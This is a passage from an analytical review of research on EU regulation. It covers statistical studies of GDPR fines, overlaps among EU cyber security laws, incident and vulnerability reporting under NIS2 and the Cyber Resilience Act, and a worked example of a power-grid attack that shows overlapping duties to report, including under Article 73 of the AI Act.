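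The paper also examines whether fines were higher when a decision cited a particular article. It uses the natural logarithm of each fine, a common choice when a few values are very large, so differences on that scale correspond to multiples in euros. The paper interprets the coefficient of 1.52 for Article 32, which covers security, as fines about 1.5% higher. It means fines about 4.6 times as high, after accounting for the other articles cited. The paper describes the variation between articles as modest because most coefficients lay between −5 and 5, but a coefficient of 5 multiplies a fine by almost 150. Many of these estimates were very imprecise, so the data cannot establish either that security failures attracted unusually high fines or that the difference was tiny.

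Ruohonen and Hjerppe also tried to predict the fines. They trained statistical models on 80% of the cases and tested them on the rest. Some models used the articles cited, the year, the country and the sector, and others used the words in the decisions. The best had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 on the logarithmic scale, so their predictions were typically off by a factor of about 3.7 to 4.5. For a fine of 10,000 euros, the prediction might be around 2,500 or 40,000.

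Ruohonen and Hjerppe call this performance "generally decent", which is generous. As a rough comparison, if fines were spread evenly on the logarithmic scale between 400 and 163,000 euros, guessing about 8,100 euros every time would give an average error of 1.5. The real fines were not spread so evenly, and some fell outside that range, so the models may have done better than a constant guess, but they do not report that comparison. Predictions with errors this large are also too inaccurate for a company to use in a budget.

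Ruohonen and Hjerppe (2020) extended the work to 294 cases in *The GDPR Enforcement Fines at Glance*, published in a journal in 2022. They state that the average error was less than ten euros, which seems to misread the logarithmic scale again. The errors were below 2 on that scale, which means a factor of up to about 7.4.

The GDPR articles cited explained only about 14% of the variation in fines. Adding the country, year and sector raised this to 51%, though the sector contributed little. Ruohonen and Hjerppe link the differences between countries to uneven resources and practices among regulators. That is plausible, but their models left out company size, which matters because the GDPR's upper limits for large firms depend on turnover. A country that mostly fines small businesses would have low fines even if its regulator were strict.

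The models would also be hard to use in advance, because they rely on the decision's wording or the articles it cites, which a company learns only when the regulator decides. The authors object more fundamentally to using such systems to set fines. They point out that the GDPR itself was partly meant to protect people from automated decisions, and they call for a political debate before any authority automates fines.

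### GDPR fines since 2020 and what they suggest for the AI Act

Ruohonen and Hjerppe warned that their predictions would fail if fines approached a billion euros. In May 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta 1.2 billion euros. By 1 March 2026, the tracker contained 2,685 fines with complete information, worth about 6.11 billion euros in total, according to CMS's *Numbers and Figures* (2026). The average fine was 2.28 million euros, but a few exceptionally large fines strongly influence that figure, according to CMS's *Executive Summary* (2026).

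The reasons for fines have changed less than the amounts. CMS lists the lack of a legal basis as the most common reason, followed by breaches of the general principles and weak security. These correspond to the top three articles in 2020. CMS also reports growing attention to AI, including a five-million-euro fine in Italy. By contrast, no decision in the 294-case study cited the GDPR's article on automated decisions.

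Official figures show how incomplete the tracker is. European authorities issued 2,161 fines in 2025, according to GRC Report's *GDPR Enforcement Tops €1.1 Billion in 2025*, but the tracker's count of complete entries grew by only 440 between its 2025 and 2026 reports. Germany issued the most fines in 2025, with 499, although Spain has by far the most in the tracker. These figures make it more likely that Ruohonen and Hjerppe's sample contained too few German cases, as they had suspected. They also calculated their 72% coverage relative to the tracker rather than to all fines.

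Large fines may not survive a court challenge. In March 2026, a Luxembourg court annulled a 746-million-euro fine against Amazon. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the court confirmed the violations but found that the regulator had not assessed whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently. The case went back to the regulator.

The GDPR's history is a reason to expect that countries will enforce the AI Act differently. CMS still considers GDPR enforcement only partially harmonised after eight years. If national authorities publish their AI Act decisions as unevenly as data protection authorities publish theirs, researchers will have the same trouble finding out how the law was enforced.

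The GDPR figures cannot predict how large AI Act fines will be or which duties will attract them. The two laws impose different duties, often under different authorities, and most high-risk requirements do not yet apply. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* that statistics like these give only limited insight into a law's effects, and that effectiveness involves more than compliance.

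Under both the CRA and the AI Act, authorities can order a product off the market as well as impose fines. Ruohonen and colleagues suggest that under the CRA this may deter makers more than a fine would, a possibility that can't be tested with data on GDPR fines.

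## Reporting incidents and vulnerabilities under overlapping laws

EU law requires companies to report certain failures so that authorities can learn about unsafe products and take them off the market. One cyber attack can require several reports, to different authorities and by different deadlines. Ruohonen wrote about the risk of such overlaps in 2024, before most of the new duties applied.

### Four policies that may not fit together

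*The Incoherency Risk in the EU's New Cyber Security Policies* (Ruohonen, 2024) examined how well four EU cyber security laws would work together. Two were new directives already in force, and two were proposals still under negotiation, which have since become law.

| Policy | Status when he wrote | What it adds | A problem he expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) | In force | Risk assessments, reports of major disruptions and staff background checks | The EU has no common rules for background checks |
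| NIS2 | In force | Detailed security duties, incident reports and new EU coordination bodies | National versions may differ, and new bodies may duplicate old ones |
| Cyber Solidarity Act | Proposal | Cross-border centres for detecting attacks and a reserve of experts for emergencies | Countries may not trust each other with sensitive data |
| CRA | Proposal | Security duties for makers, including reports of exploited flaws | Details of dangerous flaws may spread too widely |

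Ruohonen uses "incoherence" to mean that the parts of a policy, or the bodies that carry it out, do not work well together. Incoherence can be vertical, between the EU and its member states, for example if national CSIRTs are unsure what to send to ENISA. It can also be horizontal, between countries or between authorities in the same country. A data breach may involve a data protection authority, a cyber security authority and the police, and unclear roles can bring them into conflict. He also worries that confusion could become permanent, because a new agency or network is harder to undo than a badly designed policy.

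Ruohonen bases the argument mainly on his reading of the legal texts, though some of it has outside support. The European Court of Auditors had found that EU agencies share cyber security information poorly with each other, and during the CRA negotiations some governments objected to sending details of exploited flaws to ENISA. He also raises more speculative risks, such as that Europol or the EU's intelligence centre might have an incentive to turn those flaws into hacking tools.

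Ruohonen makes a good case that the system has become more complicated, but not that the complexity has done harm. He gives no example of overlapping duties delaying a response or costing a company money, and he expects the four policies to improve security overall. An AI company may face more overlap than he describes, because he mostly sets data protection aside and does not cover the AI Act.

### From a near miss to a crisis

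Whether a company has to report an event depends on how the law classifies it. Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti (2025), in *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management in the European Union*, arrange the categories as a ladder:

- **Near miss:** an event that could have compromised data or services, but that someone or something stopped. Reporting is voluntary.
- **Incident:** an event that did compromise data or services. Reporting is voluntary unless the incident also fits one of the categories below.
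- **Severe incident (CRA):** an event that harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect data or functions, or that could let malicious code run. The product's maker must report it.
- **Significant incident (NIS2):** an event that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to an organisation, or considerable damage to other people. The organisation must report it.
- **Large-scale incident (NIS2):** an incident that one member state cannot handle alone, or that significantly affects at least two. The EU treats this as a cyber security crisis.

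Neither significant nor severe incidents rank higher in law, although the ladder places significant ones above severe ones. The CRA defines severe incidents by their effect on a product's security, while NIS2 defines significant incidents by their effects on a service and on people. If a maker of grid equipment discovers malicious code in an update before any customer has installed it, the maker may have a severe incident to report, but no power company has had a significant one. If an attacker instead uses a stolen password to shut down a substation, the power company has a significant incident, but the equipment may have worked as designed.

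Both definitions include harm that has not yet happened, and Ruohonen and colleagues found no guidance on how likely that harm must be. They expect that short deadlines and the threat of penalties could lead companies to report too much. They also describe near misses as false positives, which is misleading because a false positive is an alarm with no attack behind it and a near miss can be a real attack that failed.

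Their main example is from Denmark, where attackers broke into more than twenty energy companies in 2023 through a firewall flaw. A fix was available, but the companies had not installed it. The national cyber security centre raised the threat level for the energy sector to "very high". Even so, the authors conclude that this was not a crisis under EU law.

They add that the CRA's requirement for security updates, preferably automatic ones, would have prevented the attack. This claim is too confident, because power companies often avoid automatic updates in case an unexpected restart interrupts supply. Ruohonen acknowledges elsewhere that automatic patching may be harder in industrial settings.

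In a crisis, the national CSIRTs would work with EU-CyCLONe, a network that NIS2 set up to manage large-scale incidents. The country holding the presidency of the Council of the EU would decide whether to activate the EU's political response, after consulting the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief. Ruohonen and colleagues fear that these consultations could take too long during a fast-moving attack, but they knew of no Europe-wide cyber crisis that could test this.

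### Who must report an exploited flaw

Ruohonen and Timmers (2024), in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, explain that makers must also report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products, even without a severe incident. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Vulnerabilities that researchers find in good faith do not count, and a maker may still quietly fix a vulnerability that nobody has exploited.

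The maker reports to a national CSIRT and to ENISA through a common platform. The CSIRT then informs the market surveillance authorities and its counterparts in the countries where the product is available. For software sold online, that could mean every CSIRT in the EU. The maker must also tell affected users, and a CSIRT can tell them too. This partly addresses a concern in the 2025 paper that operators might not hear about a severe incident in a product they use.

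The route to ENISA was controversial. The Commission had proposed that makers report to ENISA, which would then inform the CSIRTs. Under the final law, the CSIRT controls how the report is passed on and may delay this in exceptional circumstances. Ruohonen and Timmers list three conditions, such as an imminent security risk from sharing the report, and consider them loose enough to justify delay in most cases. The CRA is stricter than this suggests, because it allows a delay only for as long as strictly necessary, and the three conditions mainly determine when ENISA may at first receive only an outline of the report.

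It is also unclear whose evidence counts. A maker that does not look for attacks may never have to report any, although an authority with its own evidence could later find that the maker broke the law. The United States has a similar list, the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, but it includes a flaw only if there are clear instructions for dealing with it, whereas makers must report under the CRA even if no fix exists. The American list also accepts attacks on decoy systems, which might not meet the CRA's test because the owner of a decoy invites them.

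The duty extends to foundations that support commercially used open-source software, though they cannot be fined. Makers that find a flaw in someone else's component, including an open-source one, must tell whoever maintains it. Ruohonen and Timmers do not consider the new duties substantial overall, because responsible makers already did much of what is now required. However, a 24-hour deadline may require a small firm to keep someone on call every weekend.

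Ruohonen's 2026 study of the EU's vulnerability database describes the system just before these reports became mandatory. The records of exploited flaws go back to about 2015 because ENISA imported older ones from other databases. Flaws coordinated by European authorities appear only from late 2024, but their number has grown quickly. About 12% of the flaws studied had an identifier from the software platform GitHub, which suggests the database covers at least some open-source software.

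Many records of exploited flaws came directly from large companies, especially Microsoft, and Ruohonen found no documentation of how these companies decide that attackers are using a flaw. The estimated chances of exploitation also call for caution, because they averaged only 56% for flaws that attackers had already used. The median was 73%, so the lower-scoring half must have averaged less than 40%.

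### One attack on a power grid

Suppose a power company uses an AI system to help prevent dangerous overloads on its grid. Attackers get in through a flaw in a remote-access product, interfere with the AI system and cause a blackout. They also copy staff records. The power company, the maker of the remote-access product and the provider of the AI system may each have to report.

Ruohonen does not appear to have published anything on AI incident reporting, so the last row of the table describes only the law.

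| Law | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Power company | National CSIRT or other competent authority | Significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| CRA, exploited flaw | Product maker | National CSIRT and ENISA | Reliable evidence that attackers have used the flaw | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround |
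| CRA, severe incident | Product maker | National CSIRT and ENISA | Harm or potential harm to the product's security | 24 hours, 72 hours, final report a month later |
| GDPR | Power company, as the organisation responsible for the staff data | Data protection authority, and the staff if the risk to them is high | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours where feasible; staff without undue delay |
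| AI Act, Article 73 | AI provider | National market surveillance authority | Serious incident with an established or reasonably likely link to the AI system | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, usually 15 days otherwise |

The reporting deadlines do not all run from the same moment. If the power company discovers the attack at nine on Monday morning, its NIS2 warning is due at nine on Tuesday, and its fuller NIS2 report and its GDPR report are both due at nine on Thursday. The maker's 24 hours start only when the maker learns that attackers have used its product.

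Some AI systems in power grids fall outside Article 73 because it covers only high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists AI safety components in critical infrastructure as high-risk. According to EUR-Lex, the Digital Omnibus on AI narrowed the definition of "safety component", and a system that only makes the grid more efficient would not normally qualify unless its failure would endanger people or property. The system in the example probably qualifies because it prevents dangerous overloads. Its provider would report to a national authority even if the provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, because the AI Office's exclusive powers do not cover that category of critical infrastructure systems.

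The blackout must also count as a serious incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list the four kinds of harm in the AI Act's definition:

1. Death or serious harm to someone's health.
2. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
3. Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.
4. Serious harm to property or the environment.

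A power cut that ends after three hours might not count as irreversible, but the incident would clearly qualify if a hospital patient died because of it. The definition requires actual harm, so a near miss would not qualify.

The AI Act also restricts what the provider can do after an attack. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider investigating a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. A security team would usually want to patch the system at once. To shorten the delay, the provider can send an incomplete first report, which Article 73 allows, and then make the changes.

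### Whether Article 73(9) removes a duplicate

Article 73(9) is meant to limit double reporting. It applies when the provider of certain high-risk systems, including those for critical infrastructure, already has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law. The provider then has to report only the third kind of serious incident under the AI Act: infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

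The exception in Article 73(9) concerns the duties of the AI system's provider. The power company in the example is the system's user, so its reporting under NIS2 does not by itself trigger the exception. The provider would need an equivalent duty of its own, perhaps under the CRA if it sells the system as a software product. But a CRA report concerns the security of a product, and an AI system can cause a death without any security failure. Article 73 does not explain how similar two duties must be to count as equivalent.

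The result could change if the power company had developed the AI system itself, because it would then be both the provider and the organisation covered by NIS2. If NIS2's duties count as equivalent, Article 73(9) would exempt the company from reporting the blackout again under the AI Act. But if the AI system's failure led to an infringement of the GDPR, the company might still have to report the leak of staff data to both the data protection authority and the AI authority, because data protection is a fundamental right.

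### Which duties apply now

Most of the duties in the example are already in force. The GDPR has applied since 2018, and NIS2 applies through national law. The CRA's reporting duties have applied since September and also cover products that were already on the market.

Whether Article 73 already applies is less certain. Its official start date was 2 August 2026, and the recitals of the Digital Omnibus on EUR-Lex describe a delay only to three sections of another chapter. However, one of those sections contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. One could argue that providers must already report incidents in any system that fits the high-risk description, or that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, which for the grid system would be 2 December 2027.

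Providers of existing systems have a further argument for exemption. Under the recitals, a type of high-risk system lawfully on the market before the relevant cut-off date can stay there without additional obligations as long as its design does not change. A grid system first sold in 2025 might therefore stay outside Article 73 even after December 2027. If the attack happened today, the power company and the product maker would have to report it, but the AI provider's duty would be open to dispute.

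### Separate reports and a single entry point

There are good reasons for several reports. The power company knows what happened to the electricity supply, but only the product maker can fix the flaw for its other customers. A CSIRT can help contain the attack, while a data protection authority can make sure staff learn about the leak. According to *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (Galvão, Coelho and Campos, 2026), Busetti and Scanni found that incident reporting helps prompt a rapid response, but that limited capacity and reluctance to report can prevent authorities from learning from the reports.

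The power company's reports are the clearest duplication in the example, because it has to describe the same attack to two authorities within 72 hours while its staff are still trying to restore power. The product maker's and AI provider's reports contain different information, so merging them would save less work.

The Commission is preparing guidance on Article 73 that could clarify what counts as an equivalent duty. The guidance was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission still listed it as under preparation in its Omnibus proposal late that year, and Sidhu and colleagues still described the reporting templates as drafts in July 2026. Providers therefore reached the official start date without the guidance, a year after it was due.

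The other remedy is a single entry point for reports, which the Commission proposed in November 2025 as part of the separate data omnibus. A company would submit its information once, through a system run by ENISA, and the system would send it to the right authorities. The proposal covers reports under NIS2 and the GDPR, among other laws. It would also extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require reports to the authority only for breaches that pose a high risk to people. The data omnibus is still under negotiation.

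ENISA's platform for CRA reports is separate from the proposed single entry point, although the Commission wants to build the entry point on it. The entry point would help the power company most, since it could send its NIS2 and GDPR reports through one channel. The Commission's proposal did not include Article 73 of the AI Act, so the AI provider would still have to report separately.
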